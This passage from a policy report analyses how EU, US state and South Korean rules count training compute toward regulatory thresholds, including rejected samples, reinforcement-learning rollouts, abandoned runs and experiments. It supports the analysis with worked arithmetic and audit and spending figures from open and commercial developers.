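The method for counting reused starting weights, listed in the table, can greatly change the total. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model out of ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each, the sum is 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count 10^25, because combining existing models does not necessarily create new capabilities. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, and suggest that regulators reconsider if developers start doing so.

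### Losing runs and losing samples

The Commission did not adopt the experts' recommendation to ignore compute used on discarded branches either. The experts had reasoned that such experiments advance the field in general more than they advance any one model. The guidelines do not expressly address the case of a developer that trains a full-size model and then abandons it.

Several parts of the text suggest that the abandoned run does not count. The deleted weights contribute nothing directly to the released model, and anything the engineers learned from the run can fall under the exemption for human lessons. The Commission lists exploratory research only as an example of excluded compute, so a full-size run intended for release could also be excluded, even though it is not exploratory. The Commission also says that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, so a twin with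 its own run looks like a separate model that the developer never placed on the market.

That argument is weaker for a branch. Suppose a developer copies a model halfway through pre-training, continues training both copies on different data, and keeps the better one. There was only one large pre-training run, and the deleted copy belongs to the same lifecycle as the released one. The developer would have to rely on the general rule and the exemption for lessons.

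Paragraph 120 provides the main argument for counting the compute used to train a discarded model. The Commission counts the compute for all 100 samples because generating them was necessary to select the best 10. Similarly, a developer that plans from the start to train two models and release the better one needs both runs to make its selection. If software compares the models and deletes the weaker one, nobody has to learn anything from the deleted model, so the exemption for lessons does not obviously apply.

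One could reasonably distinguish rejected samples from losing runs. The selected samples become training data, so generating the whole batch is part of producing an input, whereas a losing run produces no input for the winner. But the guidelines do not draw this distinction, and the Commission's reason for counting rejected samples does not depend on it. Under the present wording, a developer has good grounds for excluding a separate run that it abandoned because it failed, but much weaker grounds for excluding losing runs if it trained several candidates to choose among them.

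### Legal force and enforcement

Following the guidelines does not give a developer complete legal protection. The European Commission describes them as non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act. The court could decide, for example, that recital 111 does not permit exempting public synthetic data. In the meantime, the guidelines matter a great deal because only the Commission enforces these parts of the Act, and it has said that it will base its enforcement on them.

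The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the AI Office, the Commission can request information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a provider crosses the threshold and fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can itself place the model in the systemic-risk class and fine the provider.

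Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption that a model matches the most advanced ones, and the provider may contest it when notifying the Commission. The Commission then considers how well the model's cumulative compute indicates advanced capabilities, along with evidence such as benchmark scores. A provider whose total includes a large amount of compute spent on data it rejected could argue that the figure overstates what its model can do. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its extra duties continue while the Commission decides.

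There is little sign that the definition changed in 2026. The European Commission gives the guidelines' publication date as 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another, which could suggest a new version, but the threshold of 10^23 it reports is the one in the 2025 text. Its summary of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026, includes later deadlines for high-risk AI systems and no change to the 10^25 threshold, though a law firm's overview could miss a revision made elsewhere. The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines whenever experience or technology requires it, and it can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

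## How American and Korean rules define training compute

Most of the American texts set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the current state laws add one sentence about which stages of training belong in the total. American law has no equivalent of the European Commission's list of what to count, and none of the texts mentions rejected samples, abandoned runs or experiments. Whether such compute counts depends mainly on how one reads "trained using" and "original training run".

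### Federal rules that no longer apply

Executive Order 14110 (2023) required companies to report on models "trained using a quantity of computing power" above 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Because the order counted integer operations, a developer could not reduce its total by switching to integer arithmetic.

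The order did not list which stages of training count. In an essay written with authors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI reads the order as adding pre-training and post-training compute together and, unlike the EU AI Act, leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data. Epoch AI also finds that compute rules generally miss the training of teacher and reward models. This reading is reasonable given that the order addressed none of these points, but no court tested it before the order was revoked.

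In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have turned the order into a regular duty for companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Because the duty applied to individual runs and not to finished models, it would have covered an abandoned run of that size but would not have added two smaller runs together. The rule never took effect.

The department's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 used the same threshold to control exports of the weights of advanced closed models. Its technical note appears to have counted pre-training and later training, such as fine-tuning, but not the collection and curation of training data. Whether generating synthetic text counts as collecting data is debatable. In May 2025, before the rule's main requirements applied, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

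No federal figure has replaced these. A later order from the Trump administration sets up a voluntary regime for "frontier models", but according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, it leaves the amount of compute for the director of the National Security Agency to decide.

### The cost test in California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, added a minimum cost to the federal compute threshold. The version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed covered a model trained using more than 10^26 operations if those operations cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

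The cost test put a price only on the operations that already counted, so it did not bring in other things the developer paid for, such as failed experiments. It raised the threshold. At the prices Heim and Koessler use, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to be covered, and more as computing became cheaper.

Under the bill's separate threshold for fine-tuning, anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model created a new covered model. Only the fine-tuning compute counted toward this threshold, so developers did not have to include compute from the model's earlier training.

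### What "trained using" covers in SB 53

California's next attempt, SB 53, adds together the compute used in different stages of training. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. (A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.) The compute total "shall include computing for the original training run" and for later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model.

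Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reads this as a cumulative total, which fits the wording. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, then fine-tunes it twice, using 2 × 10^25 each time. The first two versions stay below the threshold, but the third exceeds it, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. If the developer also fine-tuned another branch and deleted it, that branch is not part of the sequence that led to the third version.

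If a developer trains two models with 6 × 10^25 operations each and deletes one, the deleted model's compute probably does not count toward the released model's total. The developer has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but it trained the released model using only half of them. To count both halves, a court would have to read "trained using" as something like "developed in a project that used". That reading is harder to defend because the act's definition of a developer refers to the computing power a person uses "to train the frontier model".

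The main argument for a wider reading is that lawyers usually take the word "include" to introduce an incomplete list, so the named stages may be only a minimum. But a court could still add only computing that the model "was trained using". That is easier to argue for rejected samples, which are part of preparing the model's data, than for a twin that shares nothing with the released model.

The phrase "original training run" can probably cover several runs, since California's codes generally treat the singular as including the plural, and a model pre-trained in several consecutive runs would hardly be exempt for that reason. The word "original" contrasts with the later modifications, so it most naturally means the run that produced the model being modified. On that reading, it excludes a run whose weights the developer deleted, because that run did not produce the model.

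Restarts are harder to classify. When engineers return to an earlier checkpoint after a loss spike, the discarded steps arguably belong to the same run as the steps that replaced them. SB 53 counts "computing for" the run and does not require each operation to have affected the final weights, so a literal reading includes the discarded steps.

The same reading could include activation recomputation, which the Commission exempts and SB 53 does not mention. If pre-training takes 8 × 10^25 operations and full recomputation adds a third, the chips perform about 1.07 × 10^26, enough to cross the threshold. The developer could reply that the usual formula excludes recomputation. The act does not specify whether to use that formula or count the operations the chips perform.

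### An abandoned run as a model in its own right

Under SB 53, an abandoned run may make a company a frontier developer even if the run's compute does not count toward another model. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and stops at 4 × 10^25 may therefore have become a frontier developer on the day the run began.

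A frontier model is defined as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which, read literally, excludes a model whose training is unfinished. But the words "initiated" and "intends" would have almost no effect if the definition applied only after training had passed the threshold, so the better reading is that they cover runs in progress. It is unclear whether a company remains covered after it abandons its only such run.

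If a training run passes 10^26 operations, the result is a frontier model whether or not the developer releases it. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must assess and manage catastrophic risks from using such models internally. A theft of the unreleased weights that led to death or injury would be a reportable incident. These duties apply to the unreleased model and do not bring a smaller released model under the law. Once the developer deletes the weights, most of the duties have nothing left to apply to.

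### Rollouts, synthetic data and teachers

SB 53 probably counts the compute used to generate rollouts. Reinforcement learning requires them, so they fall within "computing for" it, including rollouts that score badly or lead to no update. Running a reward model to grade them seems to count for the same reason. Training the reward model is less certain to count because it produces a separate model, although the developer may have built that model only to grade rollouts.

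Synthetic data generation fits SB 53's wording less well, because generating text does not modify a model, even if the developer later trains on that text. Counting the generation as computing "for" the later training would mean counting almost any preparation, including filtering web pages. Unlike recital 111 of the EU AI Act, SB 53 does not list synthetic data generation, so it is hard to insist that a developer must count it. If a developer doesn't have to count the compute used to generate the samples it kept, it has even less reason to count the compute used for those it rejected.

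Generating synthetic data can take enough compute to affect whether a model crosses a regulatory threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as the model's pre-training, and calls this an extreme case. At that proportion, a model pre-trained with 8.5 × 10^25 operations would total about 1.06 × 10^26 if the compute for synthetic data counted.

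The natural reading is that a teacher model's training compute does not count toward its student, because the student is a new model with its own training run, not a modification of the teacher. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) argues that officials may need to include the teacher's compute, since a developer could otherwise train a large teacher and release a capable student that falls below the threshold. This supports changing or clarifying the definition, but gives little support to the view that the definition already includes the teacher's compute.

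Curl also asks whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's open model must count the compute used to pre-train it. He thinks the act seems to require this, and he worries that Airbnb could become a frontier developer by adapting Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service. The act's definition of a frontier model supports his reading, because it includes the "original training run" without specifying who carried it out. But whether a company is a frontier developer depends on how much computing power "the person has used", and Airbnb did not use the power that trained Qwen. On this reading, the adapted model could be a frontier model even though Airbnb is not a frontier developer.

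### New York's distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act once partly addressed the compute used to train teacher models. The legislature passed the act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered models trained using more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model, meaning the use of a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) adds that distilled models were covered only if the developer spent at least $5 million on the distillation.

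The clause made the student a frontier model because it was distilled from one, regardless of its own training compute, provided that it met the cost test. It did not add the teacher's operations to the student's. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the clause could cover a student trained with less than a tenth of the ordinary compute threshold.

In other cases, adding the two amounts would have covered more models. For example, a teacher trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and a student trained with 2 × 10^25 have a combined total of 1.1 × 10^26, but the clause would not have covered the student because the teacher was not a frontier model.

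Amendments to New York's RAISE Act removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test, and brought the definition of a frontier model into line with California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor negotiated the amendments with lawmakers and signed them on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

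New York lawmakers removed a provision on distilled models, which makes it harder to argue that the law implicitly counts the compute used to train a teacher model. The deletion is weaker evidence that they considered distillation harmless, because they may only have wanted to match California's law. A small model distilled from a large one now counts as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, unless a court or regulator reads "trained using" more broadly.

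### The Illinois version

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, although some of its main duties begin a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model in almost the same words as California does, so the same arguments apply to twins, restarts, rollouts and synthetic data.

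Illinois defines a developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model using computing power that meets" the threshold. Unlike California's definition, it doesn't mention the computing power a person intends to use. A company that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations but abandons it at 4 × 10^25 therefore has a better argument in Illinois than in California that it never became a frontier developer.

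From 2028, Illinois will also require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but this will do little to settle how to count training compute. The audit examines whether a developer has met the duties in one section of the act, and only companies that already class themselves as large frontier developers have to arrange one. A company that leaves out its discarded compute and arrives at 9 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, will have no auditor to question the figure.

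### South Korea's cumulative total

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, as IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* reports. The act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* translates the draft's test as "cumulative computation used for learning" of at least 10^26 floating-point operations. The system must also meet criteria that the science ministry sets by public notice. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act* lists the use of state-of-the-art technology among the further conditions, and the US International Trade Administration adds a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

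ZwillGen gives the threshold in operations per second, which must be a mistake. That unit measures speed, and reaching the threshold speed would take about 320 billion A100 chips.

The Korean word for learning is also the ordinary term for training a model, so "used for learning" does not necessarily mean that only parameter updates count. "Cumulative" implies adding several stages, as it does in Europe, but the Korean wording does not specify whether those stages include generating data or training a model that the developer later deletes. The Korean test applies to an AI system, whereas the American laws apply to a model, so if a product combines several models, their training compute might have to be added together.

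The ministry has also drafted guidelines for measuring compute. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes three methods in the draft: theoretical estimates, empirical or statistical estimates, and hardware logs. The choice of method could change the total, because hardware logs include a deleted twin's training and an estimate based on the released model's size does not. Baker Botts mentions no rule for deciding which logged jobs belong to a model.

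### Guidance and enforcement

No American state appears to have issued official guidance on discarded compute. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, with its first report due by 1 January 2027. Its page for this work, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, quotes the definitions and invited comments until June 2026, but does not explain what to count. The state's register of agency reports listed no filing in August 2026 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*), and there was no public sign of one by mid-November. That month, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing SB 53, that the choices California still has to make include which companies the law should cover.

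SB 53 lets the department only make recommendations to the legislature about the definition, although Curl writes that the department can update it. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation. Lawmakers removed this power to address opposition to the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Changing what counts would therefore require a new law, although the Attorney General or a court could still interpret the current wording in a particular case.

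The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Counting discarded compute makes an early answer harder, because a developer cannot know in advance how many training steps it will have to erase, but excluding it makes verification harder, because chip-hours include those steps.

No known enforcement action has concerned how a developer counted its operations. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026, but CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the case as being about cyberattacks by the company's agents. The same article reports that a panel of experts convened by Newsom wants developers to disclose the computing resources they use to automate AI development.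 This could make some experiments public without counting them toward a threshold.

A dispute over how to count compute may also take time to emerge. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, but the report does not have to state the model's training compute, and a developer that considers itself below the threshold does not have to publish one.

### The texts compared

In the table, "silent" means that the rule's wording does not clearly include or exclude the compute. The entries for SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 treat rollouts as part of "computing for" reinforcement learning.

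| Text | Rejected rollouts | Rejected private synthetic data | Abandoned runs | Small experiments | Training a teacher or reward model | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| California SB 53 | Counted | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
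| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent, but a separate clause covered some students | Silent |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Counted | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Illinois SB 315 | Counted | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| South Korea, draft decree | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| European Union, at 10^25 | Counted | Counted | Silent | Not counted if they help only through human lessons | Not counted | Not counted |

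## Rejected samples, abandoned runs and experiments

The laws don't address most kinds of discarded compute. How much that matters depends on how large each kind is and how much it contributes to the released model. Developers publish little about either, so the answers have to come from arithmetic and from a few open projects and financial disclosures.

### Rejected samples

In rejection sampling, a developer has a model write several answers to the same prompt, scores them and trains on the best one. Generating the rejected answers lets the developer train on a better answer than the model ordinarily writes.

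That difference is easy to calculate if the answers are independent and their quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The table gives it in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average.

| Answers generated | Expected quality of the best, above average | Gain per extra answer since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
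| 4 | 1.03 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.085 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.0008 |

Suppose answers average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10. The best of 10 should then score about 75 and the best of 100 about 85. Going from 10 answers to 100 adds about 10 points but takes ten times as much compute. Rejected answers do contribute, but each one contributes much less as their number grows. Keeping the best 10 of 100, as in the Commission's example, gives answers that average about 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, or about 77 points.

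These figures assume the developer can measure quality perfectly. If the scores correlate with real quality at 0.5, the gains halve, and the top-scoring answer of 100 is on average worse than the best of 10 chosen by a perfect scorer. Some of the compute then goes into finding answers that the scorer overrates.

For tasks with a right answer, the number of rejected samples depends on how often the model succeeds. A model that solves a problem one time in ten needs ten attempts on average for each correct solution, so 90% of its samples are rejected. If it succeeds one time in a hundred, 99% are rejected.

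Rejected samples can take more compute than training on the kept ones, even though generating a token takes only a third as many operations as training on it. If the same model generates the samples and is trained on them, and the developer keeps one sample in four, generating the rejected samples takes as much compute as training on the kept ones. If the developer keeps one in a hundred, it takes 33 times as much, not counting any compute used for scoring.

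The best public measurement of data generation is in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), an audit of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's family of language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The institute used about 4.9 million processor-hours on a supercomputer to generate synthetic data and to find prompts that the model already solved too often to learn from. This work emitted an estimated 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against 647 tonnes for all the final training runs together. The audit assumes the same emissions per unit of electricity for both, so data generation used slightly more electricity than final training.

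Data generation probably took far fewer operations than that comparison suggests, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. The audit also doesn't separate the text the developers kept from the text they rejected, so the size of the rejected part is unknown even for this well-documented model.

When a model learns from pairs of answers, as Tülu 405B did, both the better and the worse answer in each pair contribute to the update. Erben and colleagues note that only some of the answers end up in pairs, and the rest are left over.

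### Rollouts that teach nothing

Reinforcement learning discards compute in a different way. In the common group-relative form, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the training software compares each attempt with the rest of its group. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the calculation:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

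An attempt's advantage determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, of which six succeed and earn a reward of 1 and two fail and earn 0. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. The compute spent on failures therefore contributes to training, and each failure changes the model about three times as strongly as each success.

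If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the rewards produce no update. How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the task. With a success rate of 90%, the chance that all eight attempts succeed is 0.9^8, so about 43% of groups teach the model nothing. At 50% the figure is below 1%, and at 99% it is 92%. It is also 92% when the model succeeds only 1% of the time, because nearly all groups then consist of failures. (The original version of the method adds a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which can change the weights even when the rewards are equal. DAPO leaves the penalty out.)

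In each round, DAPO draws 512 prompts and has the model attempt each one 16 times, for a total of 8,192 rollouts. It drops every prompt whose attempts all succeeded or all failed, then draws more until the batch is full of prompts with mixed results. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American secondary school students. Adding the filter raised the model's score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change they made.

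The dropped rollouts in that experiment did not directly update the weights, but they showed which prompts the model had already mastered and which were still too hard for it, and the software used this to choose its training batch. They resemble rejected samples, except that the software was selecting tasks instead of answers.

Other researchers have found the filter less useful. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), a model's accuracy peaked at around step 75, and after that, training with the filter improved it less than training without it. The filter also made each step use considerably more compute. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that using groups of a fixed size discards the hardest tasks, where a model might gain most, and proposes giving those tasks more attempts. Filtering is still used, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (August 2026) builds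 on DAPO's version.

Published results often omit how many rollouts were filtered out, because researchers usually count only the steps in which the model learned. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) mentions five sampling steps for every learning step, as an illustration rather than a measurement. At that ratio, four-fifths of the rollouts never lead to an update. For each token it learns from, the model would perform 10 operations per parameter generating text and 6 learning from it. Dropped rollouts would account for 8 of those 16 operations, or half of the compute in this stage.

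The same paper calculates the average number of attempts a model needs at one task to get at least one success and one failure. For a success rate of p, this is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, or 3 attempts at 50%, about 10 at 90% and about 100 at 99%. DAPO moves on to new prompts instead of repeating the same one, so the number of attempts it needs is somewhat different, but it also rises sharply as the model's success rate nears 100%.

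### The share of compute that goes into rollouts

Morrison, Smith and Strubell report that generating rollouts for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 took 85,817 kilowatt-hours of electricity, while training on them took 12,148. Generation made up 87% of the energy used in the training stages specific to that version. The rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the chips used for training on them were idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for more rollouts.

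Learning took more operations than generation in this stage, although it used less energy. The model learned from about 18.7 billion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Generating the same tokens takes a third of that, 1.2 × 10^21. Generation took more if the developers discarded some rollouts, but it would match learning only if they generated three times as many tokens as they used. A rule that excluded rollout generation would therefore leave out most of this stage's energy but perhaps only a quarter of its FLOP.

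The choice of unit matters just as much when comparing this stage with pre-training. Reinforcement learning took 9% as many chip-hours as the model's pre-training but, on these assumptions, only about 0.4% as many operations. Anyone who converts all the chip-hours to operations at the efficiency of pre-training will greatly overstate the compute that reinforcement learning adds.

The share is larger in other models and has been growing. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was rising about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. The performance gains can also be large. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from about 10% to 71% on AIME 2024 through reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

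AlphaGo Zero (2017), the Go program described earlier, is a much more extreme case. Before each move in its practice games, it searched through possible continuations, which produced a better choice of move than the network could make alone. The network then learned to predict that choice. By Erben and colleagues' figures, the search used 540 times as much compute as the learning, so a count limited to the learning would include less than 0.2% of the total.

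Nearly all the positions in that search were discarded, meaning the network never trained on them. Yet the program learned everything it knew from the search, since it had no human games to imitate. A language model would have to generate about 1,600 tokens for every token it learned from to reach the same ratio. No published language model comes near that ratio, but the method does not rule it out.

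### Restarts and abandoned runs

The documented loss of compute to restarts is small. The K2-Horizon rollback described earlier discarded steps equal to 0.6% of the surviving pre-training, and all 40 of that model's rollbacks together discarded at most about a third of it. Its developers are unusual in reporting rollbacks.

Complete models that a developer trains and never releases can use more compute. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) audited the earlier OLMo models from the same institute. Their list of fully trained models includes six that the institute never released, ranging from 20 million to 7 billion parameters. The six used about 84 of the 913 megawatt-hours used for complete training runs, or 9%, and the largest of them accounted for most of the 84. The institute trained them for internal experiments,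 so they were not failed candidates for release.

The list also includes a real pair of twin models, two versions of OLMo 7B that took 149 and 114 megawatt-hours to train. The institute released both, so neither counts as discarded. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the developers fine-tuned twice with different learning rates (the setting that determines how far each update moves the weights), using about 9,000 chip-hours each time, and merged the two results instead of discarding one. If they had kept only the better result, half of that compute would have gone into weights that were not in the final model.

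No frontier developer appears to have published how much compute it used on an abandoned full-size run. The table for rejected samples can still be used to estimate what a discarded run might contribute. Training two models and keeping the better one yields an expected gain of 0.56 standard deviations for twice the compute, and keeping the best of four yields 1.03 for four times the compute.

The value of training two models and keeping the better one depends on how much the runs vary. Suppose doubling the compute of a single run would reduce its error by 3%. Choosing the better of two runs would match that only if the standard deviation between runs were more than 5% of the error. Repeated runs of the same recipe probably vary far less. If the standard deviation were 0.5%, the discarded run would contribute an improvement of less than 0.3%, about a tenth of what the developer would gain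 by using the same compute to train one model for longer.

Developers can use much less compute on selection by choosing early. Suppose a team starts four runs, stops three of them a tenth of the way through and finishes the most promising. This takes 1.3 times the compute of one run. If early results correlate with final ones at 0.7, the expected gain is about 0.72 standard deviations, more than from choosing the better of two complete runs. A rational developer would therefore abandon many runs early and few late, unless the late ones failed for reasons nobody could foresee.

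Larger gains come from comparing different recipes. The K2-Horizon developers used small models to choose a batch size, and in those models the better setting lowered the error about as much as the hypothetical doubling of compute would, and sometimes more. Such comparisons take less compute because they don't require full-size models, which is why most discarded training consists of experiments.

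### What companies spend on experiments

The best-known estimate of compute used for experiments is Epoch AI's, for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI started from press reports that put OpenAI's spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute spread over "multiple years". It assumed this meant two years, doubled the second figure, and arrived at a total of $5 billion for research and development.

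Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs behind the models OpenAI released between about April 2024 and March 2025. GPT-4.5 was the most expensive. Epoch AI assumed that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying all the low values gives $130 million, and multiplying all the high ones gives $1.2 billion. The central estimate for all the released models combined is about $500 million, a tenth of the total.

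The remaining nine-tenths is uncertain. The spending figures come from documents OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the end of the year. Nobody outside the company knows how it separated "training" from "research". Even if GPT-4.5 had cost the full $1.2 billion, the final runs would still be a minority of the spending.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared those disclosures with the estimated training compute of the models each company released. They converted FLOP into dollars using ranges for chip prices and utilisation, and ran 50,000 simulations to account for the uncertainty. They estimated that final training runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million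 and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

Both percentages are rough. A large part of MiniMax's figure comes from a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, its share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. This understates the share, because the research behind those models stays in the total. Z.ai's disclosure covers services bought from other companies but not hardware it owns. If it used that hardware for research, final runs were an even smaller share of the total.

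Some of the money spent outside the final runs paid for synthetic data that went into the released models, and some paid for basic research and work on later models. That spending therefore shouldn't all be counted as discarded, or all assigned to the released models. A company's yearly accounts don't show which experiments belong to which model.

Spending also overstates the share of operations that goes to work other than final runs. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If final runs take 10% of the spending and reach 30% of the chips' top speed, while all other work reaches 15%, final runs account for 18% of the FLOP. The ratio of other work to final runs falls from 9 to 1 in spending to about 4.5 to 1 in FLOP. A poorly used chip performs fewer operations per hour, so Morrison, Smith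 and Strubell are wrong to conclude from the same difference in efficiency that the gap would be wider in FLOP.

### What open projects measured

Environmental audits measure experiments more directly because they draw on the developers' own records. The earliest concerns BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that an international group of researchers trained in 2022. *BLOOM* (2022) attributes about 37% of the project's computing emissions to the final training and the remaining 63% to other work, such as intermediate runs and evaluation. Evaluation is not training under any of the definitions discussed so far, so the 63% is an upper limit on the share from discarded training.

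Morrison, Na and colleagues estimated the electricity used for the earlier OLMo models by recording power use several times a second on a sample of the machines and scaling up the results. Development used 459 megawatt-hours over 813 runs, and complete training runs used 913, so development accounted for a third of the total. That share rises to 40% if the six unreleased models are counted as development. In chip-hours, development was 41% of the total even without those models.

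The later audit describes the earlier result as about half of all compute, which doesn't match these figures, so the increase is larger than stated. For Olmo 3, development took 6.85 million of 8.34 million chip-hours (82%), not counting generating synthetic data, or 4.6 chip-hours for every chip-hour of final training.

Most of the increase comes from the number of stages. Pre-training had the lowest development share, at 68.5%, because its final runs were so large. In mid-training, a shorter stage on carefully chosen data, the developers used 2.4 million chip-hours to compare data mixtures for final runs that took 62,000. Every later stage had a share above 91%, because each had its own settings to test. "Development" covers searches for good settings, tests of individual design choices and failed runs, but the audit has no separate figures for them.

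| Developer | Unit | Final or complete runs | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM project, 2022 | Emissions | 37% | 63% |
| OLMo models, 2025 audit | Electricity | 67% | 33% |
| Olmo 3, 2026 audit | Chip-hours | 18% | 82% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Dollars | 10% | 90% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to 2025 | Dollars | 23% | 77% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Dollars | 12% | 88% |

None of these sources reports operations, the unit used in the legal thresholds, but the Olmo 3 figures can be roughly converted. Pre-training the two final models took about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, at around 30% of the chips' top speed. If the development work was equally efficient, it took 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and if it reached only 10%, it took 2.4 × 10^24. Development therefore took between about 1.7 and 5 times as many FLOP as the final pre-training, and it served two sizes of model and several versions of each.

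### What experiments contribute

The value of an experiment has little to do with how much compute it uses. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one from the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The experiments for the transformer, the network design that nearly all large language models are based on, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Training Llama 3.1 405B, which uses that design, took about a million times as much.

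A quarter of the techniques needed almost no compute, because they do the same mathematics faster and a short test can confirm that they work. Researchers could have developed about half with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. But among techniques that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.4. If that continues, the typical technique will need about 10^24 FLOP by 2028.

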